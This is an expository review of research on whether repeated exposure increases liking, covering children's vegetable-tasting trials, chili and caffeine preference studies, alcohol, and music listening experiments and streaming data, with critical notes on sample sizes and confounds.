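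Children who received stickers for tasting a vegetable did not end up liking it less than unrewarded children did. This is evidence against the worry that a child who eats cabbage for stickers will decide that it isn't worth eating for its own sake. Maimaran and Fishbach propose a similar effect for health messages, in which even a three-year-old may infer that a food is less tasty if an adult says it will make her strong. According to The Psychologist, the Cooke team explains the harm that earlier laboratory studies found from rewards by noting that those studies often used foods the children already liked. A child who already likes a food has more room to like it less. *Facilitating or undermining?* (2011), a review of the research on rewards, also suggests that the results depend on how much the child likes the food at the start and on whether researchers measure liking or intake. The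 trial therefore supports giving a sticker for tasting a disliked vegetable, but not for eating a food the child already likes.

It doesn't show that stickers themselves create liking, since the unrewarded children came to like the vegetable about as much. Stickers probably help by getting a reluctant child to taste it, which may matter more at home than with an experimenter. Cooke's team suggested that praise would suit families better, because parents can't easily give stickers to one child and not to a sibling. But *A Systematic Review of Methods for Increasing Vegetable Consumption in Early Childhood* (Holley, Farrow and Haycraft, 2017) summarises a later home trial with 173 three- and four-year-olds, in which material rewards increased liking and intake more than no treatment did, and praise had no reliable effect. Perhaps children hear so much praise from their parents that a little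 more makes no difference.

Maxwell and colleagues adapted Tiny Tastes for 50 children aged 7 to 12 at a summer camp in Los Angeles. Staff offered five unpopular vegetables every day for two weeks and praised the children for tasting them. Average liking for these rose from 3.1 to 3.6 on a five-point scale over four weeks, while liking for seven other vegetables fell from 4.0 to 3.8. Maxwell's team take this as a sign that tasting worked, but low scores tend to rise and high ones to fall on a second test even without any intervention. Only 28 children stayed to the end, and their liking did not rise significantly for any single vegetable.

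### Plain repetition, sweetness and added energy

Adding sugar or oil did not make repeated tasting more effective in the artichoke trials that Caton and colleagues pooled. Of the children given plain purée, 46% were "learners", whose intake rose steadily. The figure was also 46% with added sugar, but only 28% with added oil. After allowing for age and other traits, the researchers estimated that adding oil reduced the gain in intake of plain purée by about 35 g.

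As in the Danish trial with fava beans, the plain group had already been eating the dish that everyone was given at the final test. But the sweetened group hadn't, and did just as well, so familiarity with that dish can't be the whole explanation. Caton's team suspect that children ate less of the oily purée because they had learned to expect it to fill them up. The oil also changed the purée's taste and texture.

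Other comparisons have mostly had similar results. In a French study that Holley and colleagues cover, 151 toddlers tasted salsify eight times, either plain, with extra salt or with nutmeg. Acceptance rose in every group, and rose most in the plain group. In a Dutch study of 28 children, intake of a vegetable soup rose whether or not it contained extra energy. Just after the trial, the children preferred the flavour that came with more energy, but this preference had faded two months later.

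In *Increasing vegetable intakes*, studies that added a liked flavour had the highest success rate, with 12 of 14 reporting some success, compared with 16 of 23 that used repetition and four of six that added nutrients. But many of the flavour-pairing studies had no group that received repetition alone, so these counts can't show that the flavour added anything. The review also warns that experimenters in many "exposure" studies praised the children or ate the food with them.

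Very bitter vegetables may be an exception. Capaldi-Phillips and Wadhera gave 29 preschoolers seven tastings of Brussels sprouts and cauliflower, either plain or with cream cheese. Plain tasting worked for cauliflower but not for sprouts. Children who had eaten the sprouts with cream cheese were more likely to say they liked them plain afterwards, though they didn't eat more. Holley and colleagues point out that the researchers measured success only by how many children liked or ate the sprouts at the end, so a child who went from spitting them out to nibbling them might still have counted as a failure. The study had few children and no untreated group, so it justifies testing bitter vegetables again but is weak evidence against offering sprouts plain.

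Sauce can also get children to eat more of a vegetable without teaching them to like it. In another American study, preschoolers who were sensitive to bitterness ate 14.7 g of a bitter vegetable with dip and 8.1 g without. The dip may simply have hidden the taste, so the result isn't evidence that the children learned to like the vegetable itself.

### Spacing, age and fussiness

Karagiannaki and colleagues varied the interval between tastings. They analysed 159 Danish children aged three to six, most of whom had seven servings of grated daikon over periods of about one to three months. A control group tasted daikon only at the tests. The table gives the average amount of sliced daikon, in grams, that each group ate at the tests.

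| Tasting schedule | Before | After the series | 3-month follow-up | 6-month follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twice a week (47 children) | 30 | 61 | 54 | 110 |
| Once a week (32) | 9 | 64 | 40 | 82 |
| Every two weeks (30) | 15 | 75 | 82 | 90 |
| Tests only (50) | 13 | 35 | 54 | 85 |

Right after the series, intake had risen more in all three schedule groups than in the control group. By six months it had risen by 72 to 80 g in every group, so the seven extra servings seem to have made the increase happen sooner without making it much larger. Liking showed much the same pattern, rising from about 2 on a three-point scale in every group to between 2.5 and 2.8, with the control group at 2.7.

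The trial is a weak test of which schedule is best. Only two kindergarten teams followed each schedule, and the twice-weekly children ate far more daikon than the others before they started. The twice-weekly group showed some signs of boredom, with intake falling from 57 g at the sixth serving to 42 g at the seventh, while the fortnightly group ate the most at its last serving. Overall, intake levelled off between the fourth and sixth servings. That is earlier than the usual advice of eight to ten tastings implies, though the children couldn't have more than 100 g at a serving.

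Age probably matters more than spacing. In the artichoke trials, the "plate-clearers", who ate nearly everything from the start, were 12 months old on average, while the learners were 20 months old and the non-eaters 28. None of the 95 French infants, who were four to eight months old, was a non-eater, compared with more than a fifth of the Danish and British children. Nearly all the youngest children were French, so country could explain some of this. When Caton and colleagues left the French children out, younger children still ate more at first and increased their intake more, but age no longer distinguished learners from non-eaters.

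Food neophobia is a likely reason for the effect of age. It correlates strongly (about 0.7) with fussiness, in which a child refuses familiar foods too. According to Nekitsing and colleagues, both traits peak between the ages of two and five and are partly heritable. They may have evolved to stop young children from eating poisonous things. In the artichoke data, non-eaters averaged 3.1 on a five-point fussiness scale and plate-clearers averaged 2.0.

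Repeated tasting may help the fussiest children least, because a child who won't open her mouth doesn't taste the food. Nekitsing's team found little evidence on what works for these children. A practical approach is to start before the age of two, and to use stickers or a dip with older children who refuse the first bite.

### Trying more foods, liking them and eating more overall

In the preschool trial by Izumi and colleagues, willingness to try rose for three of nine foods (turnip, swede and beetroot), but liking did not. The odds ratio for turnip was 3.5, so if half the comparison children would try it, about 78% of the other children would.

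Liking may have failed to rise because the children saw the food on their plates more often than they ate it. Another group had books, crafts and tasting activities as well as the new menu. They became more willing to try six of the foods, and liked three of them (sweet potato, turnip and berries) more than the comparison children did. But this group didn't differ significantly from the menu-only group, and the estimates were rough. For example, the odds ratio for liking berries could have been anywhere from 2.4 to 187.

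A British trial found nearly the opposite. Preschoolers were offered mooli, a kind of daikon, as a weekly snack for ten weeks, and those who ate it were still eating more 24 and 36 weeks into the study. But the share of children willing to taste it did not rise significantly.

Learning to like one vegetable also tends not to make children like others more. Eating daikon did not consistently increase the Danish children's liking for cauliflower or broccoli, although all three belong to the cabbage family. Mura Paroche and colleagues describe a Dutch trial in which infants ate only fruit purées for 18 days. When these infants first got green beans, they ate no more of them than other infants had on their first day of eating vegetables.

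This limits what repeated tasting can do for a child's whole diet. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has published several versions of its review of ways to get children under six to eat more fruit and vegetables. The 2024 version concludes that teaching parents about nutrition may make little or no difference, and calls for more research on costs and unwanted effects. An earlier version estimated that changing how adults feed children, for instance through repeated tasting, increased intake by 4.03 g on average. *Interventions for Increasing Fruit and Vegetable Consumption in Children*, a summary for family doctors, calls this increase clinically insignificant because it is less than 5% of the recommended daily amount. The evidence for the estimate was also of very low quality.

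The effects look larger when they are standardised. *Consolidating evidence on the effectiveness of interventions promoting fruit and vegetable consumption*, a review of reviews, reports standardised effects for such feeding methods of 0.63 in childcare and 0.46 at home, though the home figure covers only the first year. These are on the same scale as d, and most people would call them moderate. Effects of this size can mean a gain of only a few grams, because young children eat so little of a disliked vegetable that their intakes don't vary much. In a trial with 221 pairs of three-year-old British twins, 14 daily tastings with stickers raised intake of a disliked vegetable by 4.07 g, compared with 0.61 g without treatment. With a standard deviation of about 6 g, that difference of 3.46 g gives a d of 0.56.

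Trials like this usually measure how much of one vegetable a child eats in a test, not everything the child eats in a day. A serving of broccoli weighs about 30 g. If repeated tasting raises intake by roughly 4 g per vegetable, parents would have to repeat the whole series with seven or eight vegetables to add one serving to a child's diet. The gain would also depend on the child not eating less of other vegetables.

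## How adults come to enjoy chili, coffee and alcohol

Most of the vegetables in the children's trials were bland or mildly bitter. Chili, black coffee and whisky are harder to learn to like because strong bitterness and burning are warning signals. Many plant poisons taste bitter, and capsaicin, the compound that makes chili hot, activates a receptor that also detects heat (Siebert, Lee and Prescott, 2022, *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake*).

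Many people come to enjoy the sensation that first put them off a food or drink. This is surprising because repetition does little for pictures that people dislike from the start, so it ought to do little for a drink that makes them grimace. Enjoying the burn of chili is also different from tolerating it, because someone who only tolerated the burn for the sake of the sauce would be just as happy with a mild one.

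### Chili in a Mexican village

Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, studied how this dislike turns into a liking. They interviewed, observed and tested people in a Mexican village and in the United States. According to *Spicy Personality*, a review of research on spicy food by Uçuk and Spence (2026), the study included 63 villagers and 57 American students and Hispanic Americans, plus 265 Mexican children who took a brief preference test. Participants tried foods with increasing amounts of capsaicin, which let the researchers measure the weakest burn each person noticed, the burn they liked and the strongest they would accept. The villagers ate chili about three times a day and the Americans a few times a week, but most people in both groups liked it.

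Children in the village got used to chili gradually at family meals. Among Mexican participants aged 5 to 16, older ones tended to tolerate a stronger burn (r = 0.41). Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010) quotes Rozin's observation that almost everyone over five or six liked chili.

Rozin and Schiller concluded that eating gradually increasing amounts of chili seems to be enough to make people like it. But interviews and observation can show only the order of events. The children were also hungry, the chili livened up bland food, and they could see their parents enjoying it, all of which Rozin and Schiller list as possible causes. A village where every child gets the same treatment has no comparison group, so it can't show which of these causes matters. In a 2015 WNYC interview, *How Do We Grow To Like The Foods We Once Hated?*, Rozin emphasised social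 pressure and teaching.

The village's dogs and pigs are the closest thing to a comparison group. They ate chili every day in leftovers, but Rozin noticed that none of them preferred it. This suggests that repeated eating is not enough to create a preference, at least for these animals. But nobody introduced them to chili gradually, and as scavengers they had little choice of food. Rozin and Keith Kennel, a chimpanzee specialist, later reported that two chimpanzees in Pennsylvania had come to prefer spicy crackers, and that a few American pets had come to like hot food. Living closely with people may have made the difference, but there were too few animals to be sure.

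### Whether chili eaters stop feeling the burn

People who liked chili could still feel it burn, so Rozin and Schiller rejected the simpler explanation that chili dulls the nerves in the mouth and lets regular eaters taste the sauce without the pain. In Siebert and colleagues' summary, the weakest burn that Americans could detect averaged 8.04 for those who liked chili and 7.44 for the others. Each point on this scale seems to be a doubling of concentration, in which case those who liked chili needed only about 1.5 times as much capsaicin to notice the burn.

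Stevens and Lawless point out that regular chili eaters differ little from other people in the faintest burn they can detect, but respond much less to stronger burns. Siebert's team describe an experiment with 32 Americans in which chili eaters rated the burn at 5.8 on average and non-eaters rated it at 15.0. So regular eaters probably feel less pain from the same dish. Uçuk and Spence attribute much of the growing acceptance of chili to this loss of sensitivity. But comparing eaters with non-eaters can't show that chili caused the difference, since people who feel the burn less may be more likely to start eating it.

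Following the same people over time is a better method, and Richard Stevenson and Martin Yeomans used it in *Does exposure enhance liking for the chilli burn?* (1995). According to *ivory towers*, a column in The Independent, they served tinned ratatouille with a moderate or high dose of capsaicin once a week for five weeks to people who rarely ate chili and had no strong feelings about it. Participants' liking for the burn rose steadily, while their liking for an earlier, chili-free course did not change significantly. They are therefore unlikely to have simply become more generous with their ratings.

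The liking did not depend on the burn getting weaker. A single dose of capsaicin can numb the mouth for up to 24 hours, but the meals were a week apart, so the numbing would have worn off before the next one.

In a second experiment, Stevenson and Yeomans also had people taste tomato juice with increasing amounts of capsaicin before and after the series of meals. Their liking for the burn in the juice did not increase. People seem to have learned to like spicy ratatouille rather than spiciness in general, just as children who learn to like daikon don't necessarily come to like broccoli.

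This is the most direct evidence that repetition can make people like the burn of chili, but it is limited. Siebert and colleagues tested only 12 people. The burn also always came with a meal, so people could have associated it with food that satisfied their hunger. The participants didn't strongly dislike chili to begin with, so the trial doesn't show that repetition can reverse a strong dislike. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who disliked chili were mostly neutral about low and moderate burns. Starting with small amounts may therefore work by avoiding the dislike.

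### Enjoying a false alarm

Rozin and Schiller suggested that the initial dislike may be necessary for the later pleasure. In their account, the body reacts to chili as if it were in danger, but the eater knows she is safe and enjoys the contrast. They compared this to riding a roller coaster or getting into a very hot bath. Rozin later called this kind of enjoyment "benign masochism".

Benign masochism resembles learned safety, because in both a person has to find out that the burn is harmless. But learned safety explains only why she stops avoiding chili. In benign masochism, the burn has to keep feeling like a threat, because that feeling is part of the pleasure. Numbing a keen chili eater's mouth before a meal should therefore make her enjoy it less. If she enjoyed it just as much, the feeling of threat couldn't have been an important part of the pleasure.

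In the original tests, many people's favourite burn was just below the level they found unpleasant or refused to try. Rozin and others later asked 66 online volunteers whether they also liked other unpleasant experiences most when these were close to their limit. Among those who answered, 59% agreed that their favourite roller coaster was the scariest they could tolerate, but only 24% said the equivalent about painful massages. At least half of those who strongly liked the burn of spicy food said their favourite level was close to their limit.

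These answers show where people's enjoyment peaks but not why, since someone who wants to impress her friends would also order the hottest curry she could stand. The theory also has to explain why nobody seems to enjoy nausea, even when they know it will pass. Rozin suggests that nausea is hard to treat as a false alarm because it usually means something really is wrong.

If people enjoy chili as a safe thrill, thrill-seekers should like it more. Byrnes and Hayes gave 97 Americans strawberry jelly with different amounts of capsaicin, and found that those who scored higher on sensation seeking, the desire for new and intense experiences, liked spicy food more and ate more of it. FoodNavigator's *The thrill of the taste* (2016) quotes researchers who conclude from such results that sensation seeking "directly influences" liking, which then leads people to eat more chili. But a correlation can't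 establish that, and some of the influence may run the other way. Uçuk and Spence describe a Chinese study in which eating spicy food temporarily made people more willing to take risks.

Studies don't always find that personality correlates with liking or eating spicy food. Byrnes and Hayes found no direct link between liking chili and risk-taking in a laboratory task. Ludy and Mattes found no relation between sensation seeking and the use of spicy food. *The Use of Demographics and Psychographics to Study Product Effects* suggests that their questionnaire may explain this result. Their study also had only 25 participants, and a correlation in a group of that size has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant.

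PsyPost's *The paradox of pleasure in pain* reports on a study that treats benign masochism, a tendency to enjoy things that seem unpleasant at first, as a personality trait. People who scored high on it had a stronger preference for intense, negative experiences, but this is nearly true by definition.

Personality may help explain who takes up chili in a country where it is optional. It would explain why almost everyone in the Mexican village liked chili only if almost everyone there was a thrill seeker, which seems unlikely.

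### New drinks with and without caffeine

Coffee contains caffeine, so people may come to like its taste because of how the drug makes them feel afterwards. Experimenters can test this flavour-consequence learning by secretly adding caffeine to some people's drinks. They usually use an unfamiliar fruit tea or juice, because most adults already like or dislike coffee.

Yeomans, Spetch and Rogers (1998), in *Conditioned flavour preference negatively reinforced by caffeine in human volunteers*, gave fruit tea at breakfast to 36 moderate caffeine users who had gone without caffeine overnight. For half of them, the tea contained 100 mg of caffeine, about as much as a cup of coffee. Two hours later, everyone drank a fruit juice, which contained caffeine for half of them. Over four days, liking for the tea rose among those whose tea contained caffeine and fell among the others.

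| Caffeine in the tea | Caffeine in the juice | Liking for the juice over four days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | Yes | Rose |
| No | No | Fell |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change |
| Yes | No | No significant change |

Caffeine made people like the juice more only if they had not already had caffeine at breakfast. The researchers argue that people came to like the juice because the caffeine relieved withdrawal. Regular users who go without caffeine can become tired and irritable or get a headache, and they come to like a flavour that is followed by relief. If caffeine's stimulating effect were enough, a second dose might also have made people like the juice more.

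In *No evidence for latent learning of liking for flavours conditioned by caffeine*, Yeomans, Ripley, Lee and colleagues (2001) tested whether people could learn to associate a flavour with caffeine while they were not in withdrawal, then show a liking for it later when they were. They divided 52 moderate caffeine users into four groups of 13. One group had a new drink with caffeine on four days when they were not deprived of caffeine, then again on a fifth day when they were. Their liking for the drink did not change, even on the fifth day. Liking rose in the group who were deprived every day and got caffeine, and fell in the group who were deprived and got a placebo. With 13 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

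Withdrawal also affects whether people show a liking they have already learned. In another experiment, 32 moderate caffeine users drank one new flavour with caffeine and another without it, four times each. They came to like the caffeinated flavour more, but the increase was significant only when they were tested while deprived of caffeine. Someone may therefore love her first coffee of the morning and be indifferent to her third. Yeomans, Jackson and colleagues (2000) found in *Acquisition and extinction of flavour preferences conditioned by caffeine in humans* that the liking can also fade when the flavour is repeatedly served without caffeine.

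### People who don't use caffeine

If people come to like a caffeinated drink because it relieves withdrawal, caffeine should not increase liking in people who don't normally use it. *How habitual caffeine consumption and dose influence flavour preference conditioning with caffeine* (Tinley, Durlach and Yeomans, 2004) compared 30 regular users, who had gone without caffeine overnight, with 30 people who used little or none. Everyone rated five fruit teas, then drank their middle-ranked tea four more times. The caffeine doses were equivalent to 70 or 140 mg for a 70 kg person.

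| Caffeine in the tea | Regular users, deprived | People who used little or none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Liking tended to fall | Liking rose |
| 1 mg per kg of body weight | Liking rose | No change |
| 2 mg per kg | Liking tended to rise | No change |

The top row best separates the effect of repetition from that of the drug. Both groups drank the same caffeine-free tea equally often, but only those who weren't in withdrawal came to like it more. The regular users may have associated the tea with a headache that didn't go away. A placebo is therefore not a neutral comparison for someone in withdrawal, and part of the gap between caffeine and placebo in these trials comes from the placebo drink becoming less pleasant. Each cell in the table represents only ten people, so larger studies need to replicate the pattern.

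Dack and Reed (2009), in *Caffeine reinforces flavor preference and behavior in moderate users*, found a similar split. Liking for a caffeinated drink rose among 10 moderate users and fell among 15 light users. The moderate users also ate more sweets of the colour paired with the caffeinated drink, which suggests that caffeine can affect what people choose as well as what they say they like.

Relief from withdrawal doesn't explain every result. In another five-day experiment, people rated new drinks as more acceptable from day to day, but rated drinks with caffeine lower than those without it, whether or not they regularly consumed caffeine. The researchers thought the taste of the caffeine had put people off. Rats that have never had caffeine can learn to prefer a flavour paired with a low dose, although higher doses tend to put them off. Since these rats have no withdrawal to relieve, a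 small dose may sometimes be rewarding in itself.

Two trials avoided the problem of caffeine's taste. In *Caffeine increases liking and consumption of novel-flavored yogurt* (2013), researchers gave 62 adults caffeine or a placebo in a drink alongside the yogurt. The caffeine group came to like a low-energy yogurt more than the placebo group did. The other trial, *Caffeine increases sugar-sweetened beverage consumption in a free-living population*, used a lemon drink with so little caffeine that trained tasters couldn't detect it. People liked it more than a caffeine-free version and drank more of it in their daily lives. Some may have been in mild withdrawal when they drank it, so the trial can't show whether they liked it for the stimulation or for relief from withdrawal.

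Most of the evidence suggests that caffeine increases liking mainly in regular users who have gone without it, though it doesn't prove that they are the only ones. Relief from withdrawal can strengthen a coffee habit, but it doesn't explain how people first come to like coffee, because a person has to drink it regularly before she has any withdrawal to relieve. Sugar, milk, company or plain repetition presumably keeps her drinking it until then.

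Drinkers may not know that caffeine has shaped their taste. In *Why Do You Drink Caffeine?*, a survey of people's motives, every type of caffeine drinker rated taste as highly important. Taste may indeed be an important motive, even if they like it partly because relief has so often followed it.

### Getting used to bitterness

Fruit tea isn't very bitter, so most of these trials show how people come to like a fairly neutral flavour, not how they overcome a dislike. *Influence of caffeine on the liking of novel-flavored soda in adolescents* (2012) comes closer to showing the latter. Caffeine first reduced the adolescents' liking for a new soda, but they liked it more as they went on drinking it. The soda also came to taste less bitter to the group that got 2 mg of caffeine per kg of body weight. The researchers suggest that adolescents may become regular caffeine users by getting used to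 the bitterness.

That differs from the ratatouille trial, in which people came to like the burn without feeling it less. The soda drinkers may have been learning to tolerate caffeine's bitterness rather than enjoy it. At the end of the trial, they ranked the soda no higher among the drinks and drank no more of it, so the change may have been too small to matter outside the laboratory.

People also differ in how bitter things taste to them. Researchers often test this with PROP, a chemical that is bitter to some people and almost tasteless to others, partly because of differences in a gene called TAS2R38. Siebert and colleagues report that people's response to capsaicin is related to their response to PROP but not to their version of TAS2R38. The response to PROP must therefore depend on something besides this gene, and predicting who will like coffee from the gene alone would be risky. People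 also inherit differences in how fast they break down caffeine, so a gene that is more common among coffee drinkers may have nothing to do with taste.

Twin studies can estimate how much inherited differences matter overall. In a Finnish study, 331 twins tasted capsaicin jelly, and genes accounted for an estimated 18% to 58% of the variation in how much they liked the burn. An earlier American study found a correlation of 0.44 between identical twins in how spicy they liked their food, and −0.08 between non-identical twins. Genetic influence is usually estimated roughly as twice the difference between the two correlations, which here comes to 104%. A figure above 100% is impossible, so the sample of 144 people was probably too small for a reliable estimate.

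People with sensitive mouths may still be able to learn to like chili, because genes can account for much of the variation within a group even when everyone in it has acquired the taste. *Taste Perception and Caffeine Consumption* reports brain scans in which regular caffeine users and non-users responded differently to less than a teaspoon of each test liquid. That is too little for the caffeine itself to explain the difference, but the scans can't show whether years of drinking coffee changed people's responses or whether they differed before they started.

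### Beer and spirits

Alcohol is harder to study because several possible causes of liking occur together. Beer is bitter and spirits burn, but they also make people drunk, and beer contains calories. Drinkers usually know what effect to expect, and many have their first drinks with friends. Someone who enjoys her tenth beer more than her first may have got used to the taste, or she may associate it with feeling relaxed or with good company.

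An experimenter could use the caffeine method to separate taste from intoxication. People would drink one new flavour with alcohol and another without it, then rate both without alcohol. It would be hard to keep them from guessing which drink contained alcohol. In the lemon-drink trial, only 51% of those who got caffeine correctly guessed that they had, but most people notice when they are getting drunk. The dose would have to be small, and might then be too small for them to learn to like the flavour.

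A balanced placebo design can test the effect of expectation. Half the participants get alcohol and half don't, and the experimenter tells half of each group that their drink is alcoholic. If people come to like an alcohol-free beer more when they believe it is alcoholic, the drug can't be the reason. Repeating the experiment with people drinking alone and in groups would show how much company adds to their liking.

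Surveys can't separate these influences. When Rozin and others asked 243 American students and 147 online volunteers how much they liked various unpleasant things, people who liked beer also tended to like Scotch, and men liked both more than women did. Among the students, liking these drinks had a correlation of 0.50 with disinhibition, a part of sensation seeking. But the disinhibition questionnaire also asks about drinking and parties, so the correlation is partly between two measures of liking to drink, and it doesn't show how people came to like the taste.

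### What repetition does on its own

The clearest sign that repetition alone can increase liking comes from the caffeine-free tea in the experiment by Tinley and colleagues. People who used little or no caffeine came to like it after four more cups, while their liking for the teas they didn't drink stayed the same. The tea was mild, and the researchers hadn't chosen it for being disliked, so the result is close to an ordinary mere exposure effect.

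The evidence is weaker for sensations that people dislike from the start. The village children had years of practice, but they also had food and company, and the adults who ate hot ratatouille had a meal with every exposure. Repetition probably helps by giving people time to discover that the burn is harmless or to connect it with something they enjoy. If so, the number of encounters matters less than what happens during them, which would also explain why the same fruit tea became more pleasant for one group and less pleasant for another.

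A trial could test this by giving people who don't drink coffee either ordinary or decaffeinated black coffee every day for several months. Both groups would taste the same bitter drink repeatedly, but only one would get caffeine. If relief from withdrawal matters most, the groups should like their coffee about equally in the first week or two, and the caffeine group should then come to like it more as its members become dependent. A third group that tasted coffee only at the start and the end would show how much of the change was due to repetition.

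## Music: listening experiments and streaming records

A song contains no caffeine or calories, so the effect of repetition is easier to separate from other rewards than with coffee or a hot ratatouille. People also tend to hear a popular song far more often than they look at any one picture. Yet in the experiments that Montoya and colleagues pooled, liking followed an inverted U for every type of visual item but not for sounds. Individual listening experiments suggest that the shape of this curve depends a good deal on how people listen.

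### Listening closely and overhearing

In *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (2004), Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner ran three experiments with 150 students. Some listened closely because they had to answer a question about the music each time. Others heard the music quietly in the left ear while following a Stephen King story in the right, pressing one key for every "the" and another for every "and". Afterwards, the students rated how much they liked the pieces they had heard and some new ones, and how sure they were that they had heard each one before.

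The first experiment used strings of five to nine piano notes, equally long and loud and in no particular key, and close listeners had to count the notes. The second used 15-second extracts from recordings of Bach, Mozart, Tchaikovsky and others, and close listeners named the lead instrument. The third used bare notes again, but played on six different instruments. In *Liking for happy- and sad-sounding music*, Schellenberg, Peretz and Vieillard (2008) later followed the same procedure with 108 students, who heard piano versions of little-known classical pieces.

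| What students heard | Times heard | Liking among close listeners | Liking among those overhearing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare piano notes | 4, 16 or 64 | No change | Rose |
| Orchestral recordings | 2, 8 or 32 | Rose until 8, then fell back to the start | Rose |
| Bare notes on six instruments | 4, 16 or 64 | Small rise and fall, with a peak at 4 | Rose |
| Classical pieces on piano | 2, 8 or 32 | Rose until 2, then fell below the start | Rose slowly |

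Liking fell most for real music. Average liking among close listeners varied by 1.15 points on a seven-point scale for the orchestral extracts, but by only 0.53 for the notes on six instruments. The number of hearings can't explain this difference, because students heard some of the notes 64 times and no orchestral extract more than 32. Szpunar and colleagues suggest that a large fall in liking may require a large rise first.

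Liking also peaked after eight hearings for the orchestral recordings but after only two for the piano pieces, although students heard both equally often. Schellenberg and colleagues think the piano pieces may have been less interesting, or that judging whether a piece sounded happy or sad may have been too easy. The number of hearings after which people tire of a tune doesn't seem to be fixed.

These experiments don't show that attention alone causes the fall in liking. The overheard music was much quieter, and the close listeners had to answer the same question 84 times, which could have made them tire of the music. The repetition was also very concentrated. In the orchestral experiment, two extracts took up 16 of the 21 minutes of music. Students rated the music only immediately afterwards, so any fall in liking may have been temporary.

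The memory ratings are a problem for the theory that people mistake ease for liking and correct the mistake once they recognise something. In Schellenberg's data, liking and recognition rose together until recognition reached about 5.5 out of 7, after which liking fell. Students who overheard real music also came to both like and recognise it more. Only the bare piano notes became more likeable without becoming more recognisable.

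### One hearing a day

In *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, Madison and Schiölde (2017) spread the hearings out, which is closer to how people usually listen than playing the same 15 seconds of Bach 32 times in one sitting. Fifteen Swedish adults took home CDs of 40 unfamiliar instrumental extracts in popular styles, each about a minute long, and played them once a day while cooking, driving or doing other things. They rated the extracts at the first, tenth, nineteenth and twenty-eighth hearings.

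The researchers wanted to know whether a piece's complexity changes how repetition affects liking. If repetition makes music seem simpler, a complex piece should become more enjoyable, while a simple one should become dull. Eight professional musicians had rated the music for complexity, and the researchers chose ten extracts at each of four levels. Liking rose with repetition by about the same amount at every level. Four of the 15 listeners showed signs of a decline in liking, almost entirely for the simpler extracts, but none of these declines was statistically reliable.

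The experiment had so few listeners that it could have missed a modest effect of complexity. It also had no extracts that people rated four times without hearing them between ratings, so some of the rise in ratings could come from a change in how people used the scale. The extracts came from the researchers' own record collections, and the listeners were keen enough on music to accept 40 minutes of it a day, both of which would tend to delay boredom.

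Madison and Schiölde attribute the declines in liking in earlier studies to unnatural listening, particularly repetition within a single session. Their result fits that explanation, but also the earlier finding that liking keeps rising when people overhear music while doing something else. An experiment to separate the two would need to have some people listen closely once a day and others overhear the same music many times in an hour.

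### Why the pooled results disagree

Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, point out that the average curve for sounds in Montoya's analysis bent the opposite way from an inverted U, with a negative slope and a positive squared term. By contrast, Chmiel and Schubert (2017), in *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, reviewed 57 studies from 115 years of research and classed 50 as compatible with an inverted U, five as mixed and two as incompatible.

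That count is weaker evidence for the inverted U than it seems. Chmiel and Schubert treat a study as compatible if it shows any segment of the curve, so a steady rise counts as the left side and a steady fall as the right. Madison and Schiölde's experiment would count as compatible, although they present it as evidence against the inverted U. The review also combines studies of familiarity with studies of complexity, which can affect liking differently. In *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, Chmiel and Schubert had 94 people listen to five pieces ten times each over three weeks. Liking rose steadily with familiarity but followed an inverted U for complexity.

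The choice of sounds and tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. Averaging results for bare notes, symphonies, close listening and overheard music would mix flat, rising and falling curves. The range of exposures matters too, because a study that stops after ten hearings can't detect a fall that begins at fifteen. Szpunar and colleagues counted about 20 studies of repeated music published in a century, only two of which went beyond 20 presentations. But short studies should produce a rising curve, not one that falls and then rises.

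The analysis could produce that shape by itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that average liking is 4.0 for new tunes, 4.4 after two hearings, 3.8 after eight and 3.4 after 32. Liking rises and then falls, but the best-fitting quadratic is roughly

liking = 4.20 − 0.043n + 0.0006n²

where n is the number of hearings. This has a negative slope and a positive squared term, which is the pattern in the pooled data for sounds. The brief early rise disappears because a quadratic has only one bend, and the three points from 2 to 32 largely determine where it goes. Pictures could produce the same error, so this explains the difference only if liking for sounds tends to peak earlier in the range that researchers test. The piano experiment shows that it sometimes does. The pooled result is therefore weak evidence that people don't tire of music.

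### Forty plays of a new song

Streaming services record far more listening than a laboratory can. Sguerra and colleagues at the streaming company Deezer studied seven albums released on 19 November 2021, in styles from French rap to international pop. They followed plays of the 124 tracks for two months and kept only the cases in which a user had encountered the same track at least 40 times. That left about 125,000 users and more than nine million plays.

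The researchers counted a play as a listen if it lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which the industry pays for a play. They measured interest by the share of plays that lasted that long. They left out each user's first play of a track, which might reflect only curiosity.

Interest rose over the first few plays, peaked and then slowly declined. To estimate the peak, the researchers fitted a probit model, which turns an underlying level of interest into a probability of listening:

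P(listened) = Φ(0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²)

Here x is the play number, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. Interest peaks at x = 0.0048 / (2 × 0.0002) = 12, the 12th play.

The changes in the model are small, and the decline is larger than the rise. With these coefficients, the chance of listening past 30 seconds rises from about 78.9% at the second play to 79.5% at the twelfth, then falls to 74.8% at the fortieth. Sguerra and colleagues say that the quadratic doesn't fit the data perfectly, so the true rise may be steeper.

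The peak varied between songs, even among four tracks from Adele's album *30*. The researchers suggest that a song with a late peak was less like what her fans were used to. Users aged 21 or under started with less interest than older users, and their interest rose and fell more sharply. The researchers take this as a sign that younger people explore more. But the age groups may have listened to different albums, in which case a difference between rap and pop fans could look like a difference in age.

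Whether a listener plays a song for thirty seconds is closer to a measure of wanting than of liking. She may skip a song she loves because she isn't in the mood for it, or leave on one she doesn't care for because she is busy washing the dishes.

### Who ends up in the records

Listeners on a streaming service mostly decide for themselves how often they hear a tune, whereas in a laboratory the experimenter decides. Because listeners replay what they already like, one would expect streaming records to show a link between plays and liking even if repetition had no effect.

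Following the same users through all 40 plays keeps dropout from distorting the average. If the researchers had averaged over whoever was still playing a song, average interest would have risen as casual listeners dropped out, even if nobody's interest had changed. But requiring 40 plays creates a different problem, because it selects users by how often they later played the song.

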